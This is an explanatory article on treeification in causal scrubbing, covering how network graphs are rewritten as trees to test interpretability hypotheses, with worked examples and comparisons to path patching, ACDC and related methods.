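# Treeification in causal scrubbing: testing explanations of neural networks one path at a time

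## What is treeification, and what is it part of?

Treeification rewrites a neural network's computational graph as a tree in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. It is part of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a network works, and it lets researchers send different data down different paths.

The explanations that causal scrubbing tests come from mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Engineers design the learning process but don't specify what the network learns, so researchers have to work that out after training. They might claim, for instance, that a language model continues a repeated phrase correctly because one component records which word came before each word and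 a later component looks that record up. Such a claim can be plausible and still wrong. To test it, a researcher needs exact descriptions of both the network and the claim, and causal scrubbing uses a graph for each.

### Networks as computational graphs

A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes, which are computations, and directed edges, which carry each node's output to the nodes that use it. The edges never form a loop. In a neural network, a node's activation is the value it produces on a particular input. A path is a chain of edges from the graph's input to its output.

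The same network can be represented by many such graphs, since a researcher can treat a whole layer as one node or break it into smaller pieces. For a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the nodes are commonly attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, as in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. An MLP block is a small network that processes each position separately.

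Treeification depends on how these pieces connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that pass information through a "residual stream", which is a running sum. The sum starts as the embedding, the list of numbers that encodes the input text. Each layer takes its input from the sum so far and adds its output to it. The heads within a layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so each head can be its own node. A head's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

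A head in the first layer therefore feeds into many later components. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers often study, has twelve layers of twelve heads. The output of each first-layer head is available to all 132 heads in the later layers, as well as to the MLP blocks and the final output. Almost every node in a transformer's graph is shared in this way, with its output going to more than one later node.

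*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three equivalent ways to draw a transformer's computation as a graph. The residual graph shows the residual stream's running sum directly. The factorized graph gives each component a direct edge from every earlier component, which lets a researcher isolate the interaction between any two components. The treeified graph separates whole paths from input to output, which isolates chains of interactions.

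### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced the method in December 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work in that field. They objected that researchers checked explanations of networks ad hoc. One team located facts in GPT-2 by replacing the activations of certain neurons and observing that the model then behaved as though an edited fact were true. Another team offered six lines of evidence for a single claim about attention heads. Readers had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth to judge such results. Chan and his colleagues wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks that code has the properties its programmer expects.

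The usual check was ablation, which means overwriting part of the network and seeing whether performance suffers. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, notes that ablations are suited to testing claims about which components matter for a behaviour, but much less so to testing claims about what information a component is processing.

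Causal scrubbing deals with claims of both kinds by requiring a formal hypothesis. The researcher first fixes a behaviour, usually that the network achieves a low loss on some dataset (loss is a number measuring how far predictions fall from the right answers, so lower is better). The hypothesis is then a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the network. It must give the same result as the network on every input, and when the behaviour is low loss it includes the correct label and the calculation of the loss.
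- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph that a person can read.
- c is the correspondence, a map from the nodes of I to the nodes of G. It never sends two nodes of I to the same node of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have the matching edge. It sends input to input and output to output.

Redwood Research illustrates the triple with a toy network that takes three numbers and a true-or-false label as input. In the interpretation, node A′ checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B′ checks whether the second number is, and D′ checks whether at least one of these conditions holds. The correspondence maps these to nodes A, B and D of the network. Nodes that the correspondence maps to are the "important" ones. The network also has a node C, but nothing in the interpretation corresponds to it. Under this hypothesis, neither C nor the third number matters for the behaviour.

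Such a hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), so A′ has the same value on both inputs. If the hypothesis is right, a tester can run the network on the first input, replace A's activation with the one it has on the second, and leave the behaviour intact. The same swap is not permitted at B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not, so B′ differs between the two inputs. At C, the tester can use the activation from any input in the dataset. Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps as it can in a single run, then measures how much the behaviour degrades.

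The correspondence records which nodes of I and G correspond, but not how to turn a value such as "greater than 3" into an activation. The test is therefore weaker than the informal claim, because it only checks whether inputs that the interpretation I groups together are interchangeable in G. Two features that coincide on every input in the dataset produce the same groups, so causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

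Replacing an activation with one from another input is called resampling ablation. (The literature on causal abstraction, a related theory of when a simple model faithfully describes a complicated one, calls it an interchange intervention; see *Causal Abstraction* (2023).) Older methods set the activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research argues against these methods by taking "this part does not matter" to mean that the activation carries no information about the present input that the behaviour needs. The phrase can't sensibly mean that the network never uses the activation, because overwriting it with enormous numbers would then be harmless, and in practice that would badly damage the network's performance. An activation from a random other input keeps all the usual properties of that node's activations and loses only its connection to the right answer. A zero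 or an average may be a value that the node never produces, and later layers can respond to it unpredictably.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reaches much the same conclusion, describing resampling as probably the most principled option but more complicated to implement. Resampling is also a harder test to pass. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers drew heavily on causal scrubbing but found even one part of it much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages. They settled for averages, judging the loss in faithfulness "not so bad", and acknowledged that their explanations do not meet causal scrubbing's standard.

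To score a hypothesis, Redwood Research compares three average losses. The normal loss is that of the untouched network. The scrubbed loss comes from runs with all the swaps in place. The shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's outputs with the wrong labels at random, which is what one would expect if the outputs had nothing to do with the inputs. The score, loss recovered, is

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss) × 100%.

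If the shuffled loss were 5, the normal loss 1 and the scrubbed loss 2, the score would be 3/4, or 75%. A hypothesis whose swaps leave the average loss unchanged scores 100%. A score of 0% is easy to beat, because a network that guesses confidently has a higher loss on shuffled labels than a cautious guesser with no information would. Scores can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns against reading much into the percentage as a fraction. It is a convenient way to compare losses.

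The score also depends on how specific the hypothesis is. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. When the researchers named three important heads and described the inputs to two of them, the hypothesis recovered 88%. When they added a description of the inputs to the third head, the score fell to 72%. The more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

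### The tree rewrite

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) formally defined the rewrite a few months after causal scrubbing was introduced. Its test, path patching, is a simpler relative of causal scrubbing that checks only which paths matter. Path patching has to change the data on one path without changing the others, and a shared node prevents this because any change to it reaches everything downstream.

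The function Treeify removes the sharing. It finds a node with several consumers (other nodes that use its output) and copies that node, along with everything upstream of it, so that each consumer has its own copy. It repeats this down to the input, until no node has more than one consumer. The order of copying doesn't affect the result.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues work through a network with two layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. Let f₀ and f₁ be the functions that the two layers compute. After the first layer the running sum is A(x) = f₀(x) + x, and the whole network computes G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x). Written out in full, this is

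G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The graph has five nodes: the input x, the layer f₀, the sum A, the layer f₁ and the output Y, which sums its inputs. Two of them feed into more than one other node. The input x feeds into f₀ and A, and A feeds into f₁ and Y.

Start with A. Copying it, along with the f₀ and the x upstream of it, gives f₁ one version of A and Y another. In each version x still feeds two nodes, f₀ and A, so it needs splitting again. That makes four copies of the input, two of f₀ and two of A, with f₁ and Y appearing once each, and the five-node graph has become a ten-node tree. In the formula, the rewrite simply gives each occurrence of x its own label:

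G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Each copy of the input now sits at the start of exactly one path:

| Copy of the input | Path to the output |
|---|---|
| x₀ | x → A → Y, skipping both layers |
| x₁ | x → f₀ → A → Y, through the first layer only |
| x₂ | x → A → f₁ → Y, through the second layer only |
| x₃ | x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y, through both layers |

If all four inputs are the same x, the formula becomes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, which is G(x). So G_T(x, x, x, x) = G(x) for every x, whatever f₀ and f₁ are. The rewrite alone doesn't change what the network computes, and a difference can appear only when the copies receive different inputs.

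Suppose, for example, that f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it. With x = 1, the original network gives (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12, and so does the tree when all four copies are 1. Now change x₃ alone to 2. The first term becomes (4 + 1)² = 25, the other two stay at 2 and 1, and the output is 28. In effect, the first layer has processed one input for the second layer and a different input for the output, which cannot happen in an ordinary run of the network.

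Treeification separates the inputs to the paths, but the paths can still interact wherever they meet, so the tree does not split the output into four separate contributions, one per path. In the example, f₁ squares the sum of f₀(x₃) and x₂, so the effect of x₃ depends on x₂. Raising x₃ from 1 to 2 adds 16 to the output when x₂ is 1, but only 12 when x₂ is 0. Elhage and colleagues do write the output of a one-layer transformer without MLP blocks as a sum over paths, but this relies on the remaining operations being linear once the attention pattern is fixed, an assumption treeification does not need.

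Rewriting the graph was already routine in causal scrubbing. The appendix allows any replacement that gives the same output as the original function on every input, and its list of common rewrites includes duplicating a node when different paths use its output in different ways. Treeification duplicates nodes throughout the graph and, unlike the other rewrites, gives each path its own input.

Redwood Research's 2022 post uses the treeified graph to explain the method because swaps are easy to picture there. Replacing a node's activation with its activation on another input amounts to changing every copy of the input upstream of that node. The algorithm itself runs on G, recursing from the output back towards the input one path at a time, and never builds the tree.

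## Why does the test need a tree, and how are its inputs chosen?

Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps as a hypothesis permits in a single run, and in an ordinary computational graph some of those swaps conflict. For example, a graph might have four nodes: the input A, B, which uses A, C, which uses both A and B, and the output D, which uses B and C. Three paths lead from A to D: A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D.

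Suppose a tester replaces B's activation with its activation on a second input. C then runs on the original input and the replaced B, so D depends on two inputs. If the tester also replaces C's activation, using a third input, D still depends on only two inputs. D uses only B and C, which now both hold values from other runs, so the original input at A no longer affects the output. No set of replacements in this graph can make D depend on three inputs.

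The treeified graph has one copy of B for D, another for C, and three copies of A. If b, c and d are the functions that the nodes compute, the tree computes

d(b(x₁), c(x₃, b(x₂))),

where x₁ feeds the path A-B-D, x₂ feeds A-B-C-D and x₃ feeds A-C-D. All three can differ. Replacing activations in the ordinary graph gives only the cases where x₁ = x₂ or x₂ = x₃. A hypothesis can easily imply that the output should survive three different inputs, and a test without the tree would leave that implication unchecked.

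A tester can get the same mixtures without drawing a tree by nesting one replacement inside another. *Causal Abstraction* defines "recursive interchange interventions" to do this. They can copy an activation from a run that already contains replacements, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention copies it from an untouched run. Here the tester would run the network on x₃ with B's activation taken from x₂, record C, and then insert that value of C into a run whose B comes from x₁. The test therefore requires evaluating each path separately, and the tree is a convenient way to picture this.

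Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, guessed in a later comment under Redwood Research's post that a simpler approach, such as testing one swap at a time, would not have been enough. The method's main contribution is a single number for a whole explanation, and he did not see how to get one without applying every intervention at once.

The test also needs a tree because a node can matter to one of the nodes that use its output but not to another. Redwood Research encountered this when testing an explanation of induction, the continuing of repeated phrases, in a small two-layer transformer. An attention head compares a query with the key at each position to determine where to attend, then copies values from the positions it attends to. The researchers first hypothesized that the induction head in the second layer depended on the first layer only for its keys, and that its queries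 and values came directly from the token embeddings.

Testing that requires the first layer to process one input when it feeds the keys and an unrelated input when it feeds the values. Changing its activations for both would damage the behaviour even if the hypothesis were right, and changing them for neither would not test the hypothesis. The hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss. This rose to 86% after the researchers let information through more paths, including some from the first layer to the queries and values.

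Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a set of paths can express strictly more than a set of nodes. In their example, two attention layers may both matter to the output while the connection between them does not, because the later layer uses different directions in the residual stream from the ones the earlier layer writes to.

### The recursive procedure

Redwood Research's function `run_scrub` performs a scrubbed run. It takes a node n of the interpretation, the correspondence c, the dataset and a reference input x, and returns an activation for the network node c(n). If the hypothesis is right, this activation represents the value of n on x. In the steps below, a node's parents are the nodes whose outputs it uses directly.

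1. If c(n) is the input node, return x.
2. Otherwise, draw one random datum r from the dataset and keep it for the unimportant parents of c(n).
3. Go through the parents of c(n). If a parent corresponds to some parent p of n in the interpretation, it is important. Draw a new datum x′ at random from those on which p has the same value as on x. Call `run_scrub` on p with x′ as the reference input, and keep the activation it returns.
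4. If a parent of c(n) does not correspond to any parent of n, it is unimportant. Run that part of the network normally on r and keep the activation.
5. Apply c(n)'s own function to the activations collected, and return the result.

An outer loop repeatedly draws a random reference input and calls `run_scrub` on the output node. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many repetitions.

In steps 3 and 4, importance depends on the interpretation's edges. A network node that corresponds to a node in the interpretation still counts as unimportant in a particular call if the interpretation has no edge from that node to n. The first-layer heads can therefore receive relevant data for the keys and arbitrary data for the values.

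In step 3, the new datum must agree with x on the value of the parent p. Agreement on n would not be enough. The code in the earlier draft by Chan and colleagues requires agreement on n instead, although the accompanying prose states the rule correctly. This error would make correct hypotheses fail. Suppose n is the OR of two conditions, A and B, each computed by one parent, and n is True on x. If the new data had to agree with x only on n, the activation for A could come from a datum where only B holds, and the activation for B from a datum where only A holds. Both parents would then be False, which would make n False even though it is True on x.

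Agreement also has to be exact, which limits what the procedure can test. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, the procedure can't swap one input for another when that quantity differs even slightly between them. Redwood Research has experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis specifies how likely each swap is, but this version leaves conceptual problems unsolved. Another limit is that the dataset may contain no other datum that agrees with the original. For example, web text probably contains only one passage with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. If a hypothesis concerns that pattern, the draw can only return the original datum, so the swap changes nothing.

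The procedure's calls form a tree. In the four-node graph, with every node important, the call on D makes one call on B and one on C. The call on B makes a call on A. The call on C makes a call on A and a second call on B, which makes its own call on A. That comes to seven calls: one on D, one on C, two on B and three on A. The treeified graph has exactly those seven nodes. The two calls on B share nothing, since each has its own reference input, just as the two copies of B in the tree have separate inputs. (Visiting a node once for every path from it to the output can be slow, which the next section takes up.)

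The branching stops at an unimportant parent. The network runs normally above it, which is the same as giving every copy of the input in that part of the tree the same datum.

### One scrubbed run with numbers

Redwood Research's toy network from the previous section (A and B test the first two numbers against 3, D is their OR, and C is unimportant) is wired differently from the four-node graph above. It outputs the loss, which it calculates from D and the label. A and B each receive all three numbers, but only one is important to each.

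The run below starts from the post's example (5, 6, 7, True) and draws the post's other example, (8, 0, 4, True), for D. The remaining data are made up, with labels that match the OR.

| Drawn for | Must agree on | Datum |
|---|---|---|
| Output | nothing (the reference input) | (5, 6, 7, True) |
| Label | label is True | (9, 1, 2, True) |
| D | D′ is True | (8, 0, 4, True) |
| A | A′ is True | (4, 1, 9, True) |
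| A's first number | first number is 4 | (4, 7, 2, True) |
| A's other numbers | nothing | (1, 6, 6, True) |
| B | B′ is False | (2, 3, 5, False) |
| B's second number | second number is 3 | (0, 3, 3, False) |
| B's other numbers | nothing | (9, 9, 1, True) |
| C | nothing | (0, 2, 8, False) |

A runs on (4, 6, 6), which combines the first number of one datum with the second and third of another. B runs on (9, 3, 1) and C on (0, 2, 8). If the hypothesis is right, A's activation represents True because 4 is greater than 3, and B's represents False because 3 is not greater than 3. D then computes True OR False, which is True and matches the label, so the loss should stay low.

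B′ was True on the reference input, since 6 exceeds 3, but the activation that D receives from B represents False. The rules for a direct swap at B would not have allowed this. The full procedure allows it because it works back from the output, and at D it only had to preserve the value of the OR. Once it had drawn (8, 0, 4, True) for D, the draws for A and B had to match that datum instead of the reference input. The network receives only six of the ten data in the table. The other four, including the reference input, only restrict later draws.

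Now suppose that A actually responds only when the first number exceeds 3 and the second does not. The network still gets every answer right, because B responds in the cases A misses, so accuracy on ordinary inputs can't reveal that the hypothesis is wrong about A. The mistake is visible in this run, where A gives False on (4, 6, 6), B gives False on its own input, and D answers False although the label is True. If each of the first two numbers exceeds 3 in half the data, independently of the other, the scrubbed network makes this error in one run out of eight. The datum for D must have a first number above 3 and a second number of 3 or less (probability 1/4), and the random datum that supplies A's other numbers must have a second number above 3 (probability 1/2).

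Real hypotheses mix many more inputs. In the experiment on balanced parentheses, the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in one run. Two of the three important heads received four inputs each, the third received 42 (one for each position in the string), and the rest of the network shared one.

### Why unimportant parents share a datum

In the example, A's second and third numbers came from a single datum, and so did B's first and third. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine whether each pair should be drawn together. If neither number matters to A, drawing them separately seems just as legitimate.

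Redwood Research's appendix describes a network in which two unimportant nodes feed one important node and two more feed another. A tester could run all four unimportant nodes on the same datum, use one datum for each pair, or use four separate data. The researchers consider all three experiments reasonable, but think they test subtly different hypotheses. Choosing the data more independently permits more swaps, which makes the hypothesis more specific. By default, the researchers use one datum per pair, so all the unimportant parents of an important node share one random datum.

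Sampling a separate random datum for each unimportant node would make the result depend on how someone chose to draw the graph. An unimportant attention layer would receive one random datum if drawn as a single node, but several if drawn as one node per head. The score could then change even though the claim had not. The researchers also wanted the inputs in the tree to keep some of the correlations found in real data, though they were not sure which correlations matter.

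In path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues share inputs more widely, using one alternative input for every unimportant path in the network. One reason is that separate inputs can produce values that later layers never receive in a normal run. Suppose a network computes the same function three times and averages the copies, and the function gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. If all three copies run on the same random input, the average is +1 or −1, as in a normal run. If each copy has its own random input, the average is +1/3 or −1/3 three quarters of the time. Another reason is that separate inputs can make paths that cancel appear to matter. If one path carries x and another carries −x, together they contribute nothing on any shared input, but with separate inputs x₁ and x₂ they contribute x₁ − x₂.

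The restatement of causal scrubbing in *Causal Abstraction* instead draws a separate source input for each unimportant parent, and again for each of that parent's own parents, so it scrambles the unimportant part of the network much more thoroughly. Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. Sharing a source input among unimportant parents does not keep the important branches together, and a later section covers the dispute over whether separating those branches is a fair test of the network.

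### The distribution the procedure samples from

The appendix also describes the procedure without recursion, as a joint probability distribution over the tree's inputs. If the tree has n copies of the input, each scrubbed run uses n data points, one for each copy.

To avoid treating unimportant nodes as a special case, the appendix first merges all the unimportant parents of a node, along with everything upstream of them, into a single node. It then adds a matching node to the interpretation. This node has the same value on every input, so under the rule for important parents, any input can be drawn for the merged node. The network and the interpretation now have the same shape, and both can be treeified.

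By Lemma 1, every node of the treeified interpretation receives the same joint distribution of inputs in scrubbed runs as in normal ones. In the OR example, D′ receives each pair of values (A′, B′) as often as in a normal run, even though the two values now come from different data.

The proof follows the draws from the output back towards the inputs. The reference input is drawn at random from the dataset, and the next datum is drawn at random from those that agree with it on some value. This second draw preserves the dataset's distribution because each group of agreeing data is chosen in proportion to its size, and every member of the group is equally likely to be drawn. For example, if the first two numbers each exceed 3 half the time, independently, then the four combinations of A′ and B′ each have probability 1/4. Three of them make D′ True. The reference input has one of those three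 with probability 3/4, and the draw for D then picks each with probability 1/3, so each still has probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The same argument applies to every later draw, so the datum at each node is distributed like the dataset. The inputs that a node receives have the values that its datum would give them in a normal run, so their joint distribution is the same as in normal runs on the dataset.

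Lemma 1 applies to the values in the interpretation, not the activations in the network. In the flawed network above, A and B never respond together on an ordinary input. In scrubbed runs they sometimes do, because A's second number no longer comes from the datum that B uses. The values in the interpretation still occur at their normal frequencies.

Many distributions over the n inputs satisfy Lemma 1. One of them gives all n copies the same datum, which is just a normal run. By Theorem 2, the distribution that causal scrubbing uses is the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, so one fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and two independent flips have 2. Having the greatest entropy means that the inputs depend on one another only as much as Lemma 1 requires.

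The proof again starts at the output and moves back through the tree one node at a time. Let X be the inputs to some node, Y its output, and Z the values on the other branches reached so far. Because Y is a function of X,

H(X, Z) = H(X) + H(Y, Z) − H(Y) − I(X; Z | Y),

where H is entropy and I(X; Z | Y) is the information that X and Z share once Y is known. Lemma 1 fixes H(X) and H(Y), and H(Y, Z) is already as large as possible from the previous step. The last term can't be negative, and in causal scrubbing it is zero, because the draws behind X depend on the other branches only through Y. So H(X, Z) is as large as it can be. With finitely many possible inputs, only one distribution reaches this maximum.

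The argument also gives the entropy of the sampled inputs:

H(all inputs) = H(output) + sum over all nodes of [H(node's inputs) − H(node's output)].

Each term in the sum is the information that a node of the interpretation discards. The procedure can randomise whatever a node discards.

An example with two fair, independent bits is enough to check this. A′ passes on the first bit, B′ passes on the second, and D′ computes their OR. A normal run uses one pair of bits throughout, so its input has 2 bits of entropy. The tree has two copies of the input, one under A′ and one under B′, and each copy is a full pair of bits.

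| Node | Entropy of inputs | Entropy of output | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D′ | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

The OR is True with probability 3/4, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. Adding the discarded information gives 0.81 + 1 + 1 + 1.19 = 4 bits. Counting directly also gives 4 bits, because the two copies have two bits each and all four are independent. Each copy needs only one bit to be right, the first bit in the first copy and the second bit in the second, and its other bit can have any value.

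Two pairs of bits can carry at most four bits, so here the two copies are completely independent. When the graph includes the label, the copies are no longer all independent. Suppose the label is the OR of the two bits, with its own copy of the input, and the output checks whether D′ matches the label. The formula then gives 5.19 bits, whereas three independent copies would carry 6. The difference of 0.81 bits is the entropy of the OR, so only the value of the OR still connects the label to the data given to A and B.

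## What does the tree cost, and what do researchers do instead?

An ordinary run of a network computes each node once, even if many later nodes use the result. In a treeified graph, the copies of a node can receive different data and produce different activations, so a tester has to compute each copy separately. The number of copies can grow exponentially with the depth of the graph.

A chain of diamonds is a simple example. In a diamond, one node feeds two others, and both of those feed a fourth. Joining k diamonds end to end, with the last node of each serving as the first node of the next, makes a graph with 3k + 1 nodes. A path can take either side of each diamond, so there are 2^k paths. For k = 20, the graph has 61 nodes and 1,048,576 paths. The tree has 4,194,301 nodes, which is more than the number of paths because treeification also copies the nodes in the middle of the chain.

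Transformers branch much more than this. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 attention heads or skip them all, and can then go through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 routes through each layer and 26^12 paths through all 12 layers. The number of edges grows far more slowly, even with a direct edge from every component to every later one:

| Layers | Edges | Paths |
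|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 26 |
| 2 | 246 | 676 |
| 4 | 1,167 | 456,976 |
| 8 | 5,037 | about 2.1 × 10^11 |
| 12 | 11,611 | about 9.5 × 10^16 |

These counts treat each head as one node with one input, and they ignore token positions. Giving each head separate query, key and value inputs raises the totals for 12 layers to 32,491 edges and about 2.7 × 10^22 paths. Separating the token positions would raise them further. Even without these additions, a computer that handled a billion paths per second would need three years to visit each path once.

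### The cost depends on the hypothesis

Causal scrubbing visits only some of these paths. The procedure `run_scrub` makes recursive calls only for important parents, and it handles all the unimportant parents of a node with one ordinary run on a random datum. The number of calls therefore depends on the paths in the interpretation, which may be a tiny fraction of those in the network.

Suppose an interpretation of GPT-2 small contains a single chain, from the input to a head in an early layer, then to a head in a later layer, then to the output. The procedure makes four calls. It also needs three ordinary runs for the unimportant parents, and two of these runs can stop partway through the network. The network's other paths, nearly 10^17 of them, require no additional calls or runs.

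Treeification takes more computation when the interpretation is densely connected. If every node is connected to the input and all earlier nodes, an interpretation with n nodes between the input and the output has 2^n paths. Ten intermediate nodes give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. When a reader raised this problem in the comments under Redwood Research's post, the reply confirmed that the running time could be exponential in the size of the interpretation and said Redwood had made several attempts to fix it.

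*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for "somewhat complicated causal hypotheses" because of treeification, which requires part of a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) for each path. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author, also helped create causal scrubbing. The limit on complicated hypotheses is awkward because detailed hypotheses with many connections are the most informative to test but also need the most computation.

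### Keeping the tree but using two inputs

Path patching avoids most of the cost by putting only two inputs into the tree. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues send the reference input down every important path and a second, counterfactual input down all the others. Many copies of a node then do identical work. Take the two-layer network from the first section, and suppose that only the path x → A → f₁ → Y is important. If x_r is the reference input and x_c the counterfactual input, the tree computes

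f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_c) + x_c.

The term f₀(x_c) appears twice, but the researchers' software computes it once and stores the result. If the input were different in each place, the software couldn't reuse that result. In the chain of 20 diamonds, researchers can test a single path by running all 61 nodes once on the counterfactual input and then recomputing the 41 nodes on that path. That takes 102 computations, compared with more than four million for the full tree.

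Path patching saves computation but tests only where information flows. It is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis doesn't specify which inputs are interchangeable at a node. It can therefore test whether a head affects the output along a certain path, but not whether that head detects numbers greater than 3.

Path patching measures an existing quantity from causal inference, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "path-specific effect." This is the change in an outcome when a cause changes along some paths and keeps its old value along the rest. In path patching, the cause is the network's input, and it changes along the unimportant paths. If the hypothesis is correct, this change should not affect the output. In the earlier example where f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it, changing x₃ from 1 to 2 raised the output from 12 to 28. The path through both layers therefore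 had an effect of 16, which would be evidence against any hypothesis that left this path out.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried path patching on induction in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They used 100,000 passages of web text and scored each hypothesis by

proportion explained = (1 − average |patched loss − original loss| / average |baseline loss − original loss|) × 100%.

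The baseline run sends the counterfactual input down every path through the two induction heads, so a score of 0% means the hypothesis does no better than assuming that those heads don't matter. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an increase in loss on one token can't cancel a decrease on another. In one passage, the original model predicted that "Folk" would follow "Newport" again, as it had earlier, but the next word was "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction and so had a lower loss on "Jazz". The formula counts this lower loss as an error in the hypothesis, although the model's prediction improved.

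The researchers began with the standard explanation of induction and then added paths:

| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Values come directly from the token embedding | 64.1% |
| Queries come directly from the token embedding | 48.7% |
| Keys come only from the head that attends to the previous token | 53.3% |
| All three of these claims together | 28.2% |
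| Revised to let the relevant token act through every first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Revised again to match sequences of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Revised again to let one head copy earlier tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The combined hypothesis includes the important paths from all three claims, yet it scores lower than any single claim. Each claim restricts only one kind of input to the induction heads, while the combined hypothesis restricts all three.

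Researchers made the last revision after looking at where the hypothesis failed. Before that revision, the hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but about 54% on tokens where repeating any earlier word helps. One of the two induction heads also did some of this cruder copying. Under causal scrubbing, a similar explanation had improved from 35% to 86%, but those figures came from a different scoring formula and from text chosen to suit induction, so we can't use them to judge which test is harder to pass.

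Path patching needs little enough computation to run on larger models, and the researchers also used it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, they studied how the model completes a range of numbers after a phrase such as "The organization estimates that 50-". Treating two of the 144 attention heads as important explained 72.8% of the behaviour, and treating eight that way explained 98.0%.

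### Testing edges instead of paths

A tester can avoid the tree by working with edges. Miller and colleagues compare ablations of nodes, edges and branches. Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. A branch is a whole path from input to output, and ablating it requires the treeified graph.

Edge tests can isolate an interaction between two components, but not always a longer chain. Suppose a network has three layers, f₀, f₁ and f₂, with a direct edge from each layer to every later layer and to the output. A researcher might hypothesize that the only unimportant path is the one through all three layers. Cutting the edge from f₀ to f₁ removes that path, but it also removes the path that goes from f₀ to f₁ and then straight to the output. Cutting the edge from f₁ to f₂ also removes the path that enters at f₁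 and skips f₀. Every other edge on the path has the same problem, so no edge test can express the hypothesis.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original prompt but lacks the feature that produces the behaviour. If this increases the difference between the model's original and new predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

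Every graph that ACDC tests is a very restricted causal scrubbing hypothesis. Conmy and colleagues explain that each important node has a unique value for every input, which rules out swaps between inputs, and that all the unimportant nodes use the same second input. One test therefore needs at most two activations per node, one from the corrupted prompt and one from the patched run. Most of the computation comes from testing thousands of edges.

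ACDC can also miss parts of a mechanism that have backups. The researchers built a toy transformer in which either of two attention heads could produce the output on its own. ACDC removed the first head it tried, because the second was still working, and then kept the second. Its result looked like a complete explanation but included only one of the two heads.

A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of many edges at once. Barez and colleagues warn that these estimates may miss nonlinear effects and interactions between edges. They also say that path patching takes a lot of computation because there are so many candidate paths. This is a problem when searching for an explanation, but testing an existing hypothesis takes far fewer runs.

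### Exploring only part of the tree

More recent work makes it cheap to measure a single path. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, follow a change along one path and leave the rest of the network as it was. If the path starts at component a, and its input changes from x to x′, the output of a changes by

Δa = f_a(x′) − f_a(x).

The next component on the path, b, receives its usual input x_b plus this change, so its own output changes by

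Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b),

and so on to the end of the path. This is equivalent to changing one copy of the input in the treeified graph. In the doubling and squaring example, f₀ changes by 4 − 2 = 2 and f₁ changes by (3 + 2)² − 3² = 16, the same effect as before. After one ordinary run, each path needs only one further computation per component.

There are still too many paths to measure each one. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path has no more effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two longer paths have large effects that cancel, because the partial path they share then appears unimportant.

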